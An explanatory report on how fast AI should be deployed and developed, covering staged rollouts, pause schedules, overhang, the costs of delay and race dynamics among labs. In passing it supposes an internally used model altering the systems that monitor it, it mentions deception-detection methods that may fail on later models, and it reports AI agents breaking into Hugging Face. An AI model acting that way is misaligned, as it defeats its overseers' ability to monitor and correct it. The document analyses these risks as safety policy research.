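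The proof doesn't include a value for the speed limit. To set one, the regulator has to work out how fast it would go itself, given what it knows, and nobody has done that calculation convincingly for AI. The model also leaves out harmful technologies that are profitable for the firm, so a firm that learns its technology is harmful wants to stop, just as the regulator would. But Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms. With only a speed limit, such a firm could keep expanding up to the limit until the regulator discovered the harm itself.

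No single model fits every use of AI. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot feature overnight, which is close to Gans's reversible case. The effect of AI tutors on a generation of pupils would be harder to undo, so it is closer to Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Under both models, a society should be more careful about adoption that it can't reverse, so reversibility is at least as important to measure as speed.

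### Rolling out in stages

In a staged rollout, a company expands use only if the evidence from the previous stage is good enough. This is a practical way to learn from use while keeping exposure low.

Becker's Hospital Review described a small example in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatment in Utah without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

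The stages catch common errors but can miss rare ones, so the short list of mild treatments has to protect patients from those. A mistake that affects 1 patient in 20 will almost certainly turn up among the first 100, while a physician is still there to stop it. A mistake that affects 1 in 1,000 has about a 40 percent chance of turning up by the 500th patient, and the 1-in-100,000 fault from the earlier example has a 0.5 percent chance. The stages are also counted in patients rather than weeks, so if 500 people signed up in the first few days, physicians would finish the intensive review before any slow side effect had time to appear.

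Each stage of a rollout needs to last long enough for slow-developing harms to appear. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a graduated rollout like a clinical trial's. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could easily take months to develop, so even a large trial would miss it if it lasted only a week.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is an example of a later stage of deployment going wrong. Its driverless cars learned to drive on city streets before moving on to freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved highway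 patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, 2026, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*). The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the company's corrections hadn't worked. The freeway ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets. City rides and freeway testing with trained specialists continued, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The rollout could go back one stage without ending because the regulator could see what the cars were doing, had the power to stop them, and could treat freeways separately from streets, but few regulators have that kind of visibility and control over a chatbot.

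The pause may also have caused harm. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. That average doesn't show whether the cars are safe around road workers, but if passengers go back to human drivers for freeway trips, some will probably get hurt as a result. A slower rollout is safer only if the technology it delays is more dangerous than what people use in the meantime.

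A staged rollout doesn't protect users from changes that bypass it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, including many at airlines and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of the software itself, but this update was a data file, which went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one machine in a thousand and waited an hour and a half, roughly 8,500 machines would have crashed. The software wasn't an AI model, but AI companies can also change a model's instructions or settings for all users overnight, and a careful rollout of the original model doesn't make such a change safe.

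The same reasoning applies to an AI agent's authority, which can grow even if its number of users doesn't. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest letting an agent take low-risk actions alone, but requiring human confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for the riskiest. A company could treat these as stages too, giving the agent more authority only after it had done well at the previous stage.

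### Does AI spread slowly enough anyway?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will take decades to transform the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, and argue that there are "speed limits" at each stage. For example, it takes years to get a diagnostic system approved and reorganise a hospital around it. Safety concerns also slow adoption, because people are slow to trust AI with decisions that could do serious damage. If they are right, the slow spread of AI limits harm without anyone planning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that efforts to shape AI should focus more on deployment than on how fast capabilities develop.

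*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Each side can cite early statistics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, quotes figures from the original essay showing that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

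Figures from 2026 show the same split on a larger scale. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had just over 800 million in October 2025. Yet the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), still called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Little now slows adoption inside software companies. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Adoption is slower in medicine, where Utah was only starting to let an AI prescribe acne cream.

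So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly in regulated and physical work, but this isn't true of software, at least in the companies that build AI. That makes slow diffusion an unreliable protection. Many harms can occur before institutions such as hospitals reorganise their work around AI. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night is exposed as soon as she opens an account, and 1.2 billion people have already opened one.

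Criminals don't have to wait for regulatory approval either, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that their argument from slow diffusion is about jobs. Their separate answer to misuse is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on keeping AI from people who would misuse it.

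In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time of faster progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they still think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but object to resisting a technology merely to keep things as they are, and give self-driving cars as an example.

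Kapoor and colleagues' position supports studying deployment more than it supports leaving it alone. The speed limits they describe, such as drug approval, professional rules and managers' caution, can all be weakened by people. They themselves want faster drug testing so that patients benefit from AI sooner. They may well be right, but somebody then has to check which of the removed delays had also helped catch mistakes.

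### The case for releasing early

Some AI developers argue that releasing systems early and often, which OpenAI has called "iterative deployment", is a safety measure. Users find faults that testers missed, and banks, schools and governments get used to weak systems before they have to deal with strong ones. If a company instead improves its models privately for three years before releasing them, the public has to adjust to three years of change at once.

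This is Gans's argument, with the addition that people build defences as well as learn. For example, a bank that has seen a few crude voice clones can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity before the clones become perfect. If nobody had released a crude version, the bank would have had little reason to change.

The argument holds only if people notice the harm, they act on what they learn before the next model comes out, and the company can withdraw the system. A developer can't take any of these for granted. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a company gives a new model that is good at hacking to software maintainers first, the maintainers therefore have about that long to repair their systems before attackers can download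 something similar. Giving defenders early access is a sensible use of that time. The public would learn more about the model if the company released it to everyone on the first day, but the maintainers would get no head start.

### Use inside companies

Every measure discussed so far applies only to systems released to the public. A company can comply with all of them and still use its most capable model internally from the day training ends.

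Internal use may account for most of the activity. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went on things other than serving paying customers. Much of that will have gone on training and experiments, so the figure doesn't measure how much the lab's staff use its models. But a limit on public release would still leave most of the lab's compute unaffected.

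Few people use a model while it is deployed only inside the company that developed it, but those users have unusual authority, and so do the models that work for them. A model that writes the company's code may be able to change the systems that monitor it, or pass a fault on to its successor, which a billion people will later use. Outsiders are unlikely to notice such problems because there are no customers to report them and no equivalent of a motor vehicle department to monitor use. The public learns only what the company notices and decides to share. Any danger that grows with each month a model is in use starts growing during this internal use, before there is a public release to delay. Some proposals would therefore require a waiting period before companies use new models internally.

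## Does slower development of stronger models reduce the risk of catastrophe?

Slower development reduces the risk of catastrophe only if people use the extra time to make later models safer. If they don't, a delay can add risk, because existing models stay in use for longer. During a delay, people also keep dying of diseases that a more advanced system might have helped to cure. By "catastrophe", most writers on this question mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

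### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard is the danger that builds up with each month a model of a given capability is in use. For example, a model that writes a company's code gets a new chance every day to hide a flaw in it. Step hazard is the danger that comes with each gain in capability, such as when people first test a model whose abilities nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how long that takes. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk", as Binder notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

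Suppose a developer is ten steps away from a much stronger model. Each step carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and each month of running its current model carries another 0.5 percent. At one step a month, the total risk is roughly 15 percent, with 10 from the steps and 5 from the months. Halving the pace raises the total risk to roughly 20 percent, because the steps still add 10 and the project takes twice as many months, which now add 10 as well.

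Now suppose that safety researchers work the whole time, and that what they learn reduces every later risk. The two paths are then equally dangerous if the researchers halve the remaining risk every ten months, and the slow path is safer if they halve it faster than that.

### When faster progress is safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a general case for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). If all the danger is state hazard, total risk is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, so moving through the levels faster lowers the total. Stopping forever is the worst option, because even a small constant risk makes a catastrophe certain eventually. A society will also give up more of its consumption for safety as it grows richer.

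This is a good reason to doubt that halting technological progress is safe, but a much weaker reason not to slow down frontier AI. In the abstract of an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe the acceleration as "sector-neutral", meaning that all technology speeds up together, whereas a limit on training AI models would not restrict vaccine research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends such a selective approach, based on Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Done well, this would give researchers more time to work on AI without prolonging the world's exposure to other risks, such as engineered viruses.

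The case for speed also depends on governments responding well. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. If technology then advances faster than the safeguards, a catastrophe that might never have happened becomes certain. Much of the worry about AI fits this example, because a legislature takes about as long to pass a law however fast models improve.

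For step hazard, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer depends on how risk responds to pace. If doubling the pace doubles the monthly risk, speed makes no direct difference, because the risk is twice as high for half as long. If doubling the pace quadruples the monthly risk, going at half speed halves the total. That could happen if running several experiments at once is riskier than running them one after another, perhaps because the people who should react to a surprise in one are busy with the next. In that case the safest growth rate has an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in the abstract of the December 2025 version that the safest rate "may easily be high". How risk responds to pace in AI research is unknown.

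### A model of what has to accumulate

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan works out how much safety research a delay has to produce. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to promise that the risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling every month. The regulator also wants to promise that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a year late, because a foreign rival could use a longer delay to take the lead.

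The lab in this model has a stock of compute that doubles every six months, and divides it among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research moves the frontier, and does so faster as the models improve. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

Each time S rises by about 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2, the hazard halves.

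The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example of what would happen without limits. In that example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also judged that outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk could lower the probability to about 40 percent. Gan assumes this regime amounts to a one-year pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve that reduction. Each month of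 research, using the lab's usual 5 percent of compute, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when the frontier covers the upper half of its range.

### Can a lab keep both promises?

The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling.

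If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, it uses twenty times the usual share but learns only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. One halving then takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs about 17 months of pure safety research. It has 30 months in total, because development takes 18 months at full speed and the lab is allowed a year of delay.

The 17.2 months of safety research fit comfortably into 30 only if the research is about as productive as the scenario assumes. At half that productivity, the lab would need about 34 months and could not keep both promises on any schedule. To fit into 30 months, the research must be at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as assumed. The true minimum is higher, because a lab that spent all 30 months on safety would have no compute left to develop the final model.

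Gan proposes a schedule called "learn-then-replay". For the first twelve months, the lab stops improving its models and uses all its compute for safety research. It then follows its original development path, exactly a year late. Without the delay, this path would have taken half of the lab's compute. Because the lab's compute quadruples during the first year, the path now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research.

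Both promises hold under the schedule if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario.

Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss looks modest, even though they lose all the value from the first two years, because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end. A regulator who knew that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a milder schedule, with 7.5 months of pure safety research and a five-year loss of 4.1 percent, but the remaining risk would be 8 percent rather than 2 percent.

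However, a monthly ceiling on the hazard can still allow a high total risk. Thirty months exactly at this ceiling would give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because accumulating knowledge keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period.

A lab that only slows down until it meets the ceiling may face a higher risk of catastrophe than one that never slows down. When Gan simulates safety research that is a quarter as productive as assumed, the lab falls 52 months behind and the probability of catastrophe rises by 20 percentage points, because the hazard is lower but the lab is exposed to it for many more months. That simulation keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If less productive research also makes full speed more dangerous, the probability of catastrophe is about 98 percent with or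 without the ceiling.

### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The scenario's figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan says the results are what those judgments imply, not estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than with earlier ones, but a regulator can't work out from that how much the risk falls.

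In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith argues that the value of slowing AI development depends heavily on whether AI systems can safely do alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour a global ban on advanced AI, would rather use the extra time to create people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. People who trust AI systems to do the research could therefore see great value in a one-year pause that sceptics would consider almost worthless.

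Learn-then-replay also depends on early knowledge staying useful, so that what researchers learn from the first model still protects people from the last one. But a method for detecting deception in one model may fail on a successor that works differently. If half of the early knowledge became useless along the way, Gan's schedule would need safety research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, instead of 0.69 times.

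Fading knowledge also affects when a lab should pause. Gan compares year-long pauses in which the lab keeps serving customers but moves its capability compute into safety research. If knowledge lasts, the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If half of it fades, and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time is about nine months in. Even then, the later pause leaves a risk of 27 percent and the immediate one 30 percent, so the choice between these two dates matters much less than whether the lab pauses at all. Waiting until the last few weeks is a mistake, because the current model is already dangerous by then and there is little development left in which to use new knowledge.

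### Overhang

An overhang is potential for rapid progress that builds up during a slowdown or pause in development. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year but chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, developers have much more compute than before, and they might rush through several generations of models before anyone could study the ones in between.

In Gan's model, the same growth in compute means that after a year, the lab can develop models at the old pace with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety research. But it could also go back to using half of its compute for capability research. It would then catch up quickly, so a 12-month pause at the start would delay the final model by only about five months.

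In this model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The lab waits while its model is weak, then catches up and so spends less time with each of the stronger ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the probability because the lab is then waiting with a dangerous model. Both results assume that step hazard is proportional to pace. If fast progress is disproportionately risky, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second case, catching up after an early pause could add more risk than the pause removed.

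The danger therefore depends largely on how a pause ends. A regulator who keeps limiting the pace after the pause can prevent the surge, but nobody can if the pause relies on a treaty that suddenly collapses. The AI Futures Project has warned about compute that sits unused under an international agreement until the agreement ends.

Developers can accumulate better methods as well as more chips during a pause. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition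 of countries could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

### What waiting costs

Gan counts lost services as a harm of delay but leaves out the people who die during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focuses on them and considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the surgery but will die without it.

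Bostrom first assumes that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Forty years is about 3 percent of that, so if the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone.

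A 97 percent threshold doesn't imply that anyone should accept such a risk, because waiting is also an option. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very quickly and a long wait gains little if it improves very slowly. Bostrom also considers that researchers may learn fastest once they can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to develop it quickly and pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

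This schedule differs from the one that works best in Gan's main scenario, where the lab does its extra research at the start, while its models are still fairly harmless. The difference is partly due to assumptions about how much early research helps with later systems, and partly due to where the danger lies. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe comes from launching the system, so developers can study it safely beforehand. In Gan's scenario, merely running the final model is very dangerous, so a long pause at that stage would come when the risk is greatest.

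The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, *Full speed ahead*). The reading has some basis, since in many of Bostrom's scenarios a decision-maker who controlled the whole schedule would launch earlier than developers otherwise would. But in a preface to the online version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that he set aside how to minimise existential risk. That is a large omission for anyone deciding policy, because if future generations count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of people now alive, and a few years' delay would matter comparatively little.

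Carlsmith calculates how much another year's delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile, assuming a safe superintelligence would eliminate both death and the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent, so for people alive today the delay must reduce AI risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 percent a year, so for the survival of civilisation a reduction of more than 0.1 points is enough. Carlsmith thinks a delay could quite easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

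Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which Carlsmith considers too high. That rate assumes people have 40 years left to live on average and the same chance of dying every year. But most people die when they are old, and far fewer than 2.5 percent of the people alive today will die next year. Carlsmith's lower figure is better for a delay of a year or two, though Bostrom's becomes more reasonable over several decades, as the people now alive grow old.

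These background risks could change during a delay. Both writers worry that AI systems short of superintelligence will help people make biological weapons, which would make waiting more dangerous. A medical breakthrough would make waiting less dangerous, so the delay could be longer. In either case, Carlsmith argues that demanding something like a formal proof of safety before ending a pause would be a mistake, because once another year of waiting brings only a tiny reduction in AI risk, the other risks outweigh that benefit.

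### Which unknowns decide the answer?

Gan's equations can be used to check whether a year's delay passes Carlsmith's test. The table shows how much the probability of catastrophe falls if the lab pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, and then follows its original path a year late. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project. Samotsvety Forecasting gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent.

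| Risk at full speed | Fall if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes | Fall if it is a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 60 points | 7 points |
| 25 percent | 22 points | 4 points |
| 5 percent | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |

Every figure is above Carlsmith's threshold of 0.75 points for people alive today, although the last is only just above it and wouldn't be with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent. All are far above the threshold of 0.1 points for civilisation. Someone can favour a year's delay without believing that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but only if they believe that safety research achieves something. If it achieves nothing, a pause like this one slightly increases the risk, because its only effect is that the lab runs its first model for an extra year.

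The productivity of safety research therefore matters most, since it can determine whether a delay helps at all, while the size of the original danger mainly affects how much it helps. The longer the delay, the more it matters whether knowledge gained early still protects people from later models and whether progress surges when the delay ends.

The table is also based on the assumptions that the lab obeys the rules, that no rival overtakes it, and that the lab spends the freed compute on safety research. Its investors may prefer that it use that compute to train the next model.

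## How does investment affect safety?

Investment could make AI more dangerous because it pays for the chips that speed up development. Investors also expect a return, which could give companies a reason to skimp on safety. But safety research needs chips too, so more investment isn't automatically bad for safety. There is good evidence that investment speeds up development and some evidence that competition makes people less careful. Most claims about the effects of past spending, or of a crash, are conjecture.

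### Money buys compute

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital goods such as data centres and chips in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times as much as two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Investment depends on supply as well as money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

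Li Gan's model of a leading lab gives a rough idea of how much this spending speeds up AI development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compute doubles every six months and the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a lab needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast. By Gan's equations, the same stage would take about 22 months if compute doubled only once a year, and about 32 months if it stopped growing.

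The square root is an assumption. If research instead sped up in proportion to compute, those two figures would be 26 and 61 months. Slower investment would delay the strongest models in either case, but the delay could range from a few months to a few years.

### Pressure to earn it back

Companies that have invested heavily want products to sell. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023. His remark is evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry, but not that it skipped any particular test.

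*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Falling behind pushed people towards unsafe choices. The participants weren't running AI companies, but if executives react similarly, investors add to the danger whenever they keep a struggling company in the race.

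Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it won't slow frontier development on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve their own successors. A company that believes this has a strong commercial reason to hurry, whatever its staff think about the risks.

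### Why companies race

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published the simplest model of an AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The firm with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. "Enmity" measures how much a firm minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

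Suppose there are two firms and the leader is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where complete safety would set a firm back by 1. If enmity, meaning how much each firm dislikes losing to the other, is 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3, because its rival could overtake a more careful leader by cutting corners. The probability of disaster is then 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the rival would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. The probability of disaster then falls to 40 percent. In this model, an investor who helps the second firm catch up makes a disaster more likely, because a smaller lead leaves the leader less room to be careful.

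*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

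In this model, the effect of investment on safety depends on the number of firms. More money per firm always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the money on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra money makes AGI more dangerous. Funding a new competitor could therefore be worse for safety than giving the same amount to an existing firm.

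Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that three competing labs would finish the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 4.1 percent.

Gan attributes the gap to two forces. Each lab bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. At racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If labs cared only about getting their money sooner and about their own share of the danger, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough to make them wait, so the prize must explain the difference between the two figures.

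That conclusion partly depends on an assumption about how fast labs race. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would race at the speed the scenario assumes, and didn't measure how much any real lab wants to win. If the last stage takes less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces that speed.

Firms may also be able to slow down without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause or race while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one stable outcome, both firms pause when they are level with each other, as long as they aren't too far ahead of safety research. But it is also stable for both to race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

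### When a race is a stag hunt

Carlsmith argues that AI development could well be a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. He says people often assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In Carlsmith's example, a country believes there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent. Carlsmith doesn't say how much each outcome is worth if humanity survives, so suppose a world led by the country is worth 1, a shared world 0.75, a world led by its rival 0.5, and extinction 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to build superintelligence first. The table gives the expected value for the country.

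| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | half of 0.5 + half of 0.2 = 0.35 |

The country should rush if its rival does, because 0.35 is more than 0.2. But if the rival goes slowly, the country should too, because 0.675 is more than 0.5. If the rival reasons the same way, neither has a reason to break an agreement to go slowly, as long as each can see that the other is keeping it.

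The result depends on how much the country dislikes losing. If it thinks a world led by its rival is no better than extinction, a shared world is worth only 0.5 and going slowly together is worth 0.45. Rushing alone is still worth 0.5, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This happens when the country values its rival's world at less than one ninth of its own.

In some cases, neither country should rush. Suppose that when both rush, each builds a superintelligence, and humanity survives only if both systems are safe. If their failures are independent, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and rushing is worth 0.15. Going slowly while the rival rushes is worth 0.2, so each country should go slowly whatever the other does.

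Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real incentives favour restraint. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush regardless, and so may one that misjudges its rival. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". His pessimism could be self-fulfilling, because in a stag hunt a country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too.

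The same reasoning applies to companies. If investors expect the winner to take nearly the whole market, coming second is worth little, and the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Spending that makes restraint expensive

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute and has $131 billion in hand. If Anthropic had to stop training new models, it would still owe the $800 billion and could go bankrupt. That risk can rationally affect its decision about whether to slow down, whereas money already spent should not.

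These commitments hurt a company more if it leaves its chips idle than if it slows capability research. According to Anthropic's filing, which *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes, the company's compute is "a single, fungible pool" and demand for compute has usually exceeded supply. Anthropic could therefore sell much of the compute it stopped using for training. But it also warns in the filing that its infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change, so moving compute from training to sales might not be easy.

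Countries could also come to depend on AI investment. A government that fears a recession might refuse to limit AI development even if it thought the danger was serious. This is conjecture. The pressure would depend on how much of the country's growth came from AI investment, and on whether a limit on development would reduce that investment. If companies could use the same chips to serve customers, they might keep building data centres despite the limit.

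### What a crash would do

If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would buy fewer chips and development would probably slow. But a crash could cut the safety research that makes a slowdown worthwhile.

Some of that research depends on philanthropy. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the next wave of this funding will come largely from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI shares collapse, funding for outside scrutiny could shrink just when companies are most tempted to skimp on safety.

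The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is a partial precedent for an AI crash. It ended the Future Fund, which had promised grants to safety organisations and other charities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that an AI crash would differ because charities had to return some FTX money due to the fraud, but could keep gifts that Anthropic employees made from legitimate shares. Coefficient has also received most of its money so far from a Facebook fortune, though that may offer less protection than it seems, because Facebook's parent company Meta is one of the four biggest spenders on AI infrastructure.

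A crash could also leave a lot of cheap second-hand chips. Economists have studied, in connection with chip prices, whether cheap compute is good for safety.

### Who should give up compute for safety?

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from its customers or from its capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares these two options by how much each reduces danger for a given loss of service to customers. Slowing capability research also harms customers, because they have to wait longer for better models.

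Gan's lab starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for serving customers and 5 percent for safety research. The regulator is willing to let customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development. If customers lose the full amount at a constant rate, the share of compute serving them falls to 35 percent and the share for safety research rises to 15 percent.

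From that point, a further unit of compute for safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it is taken from capability research, since slowing that research also gives safety knowledge time to build up. How much the delay harms customers depends on whether the chips used for capability research can serve them once the final model is finished. If so, customers lose a lot with every month of delay.

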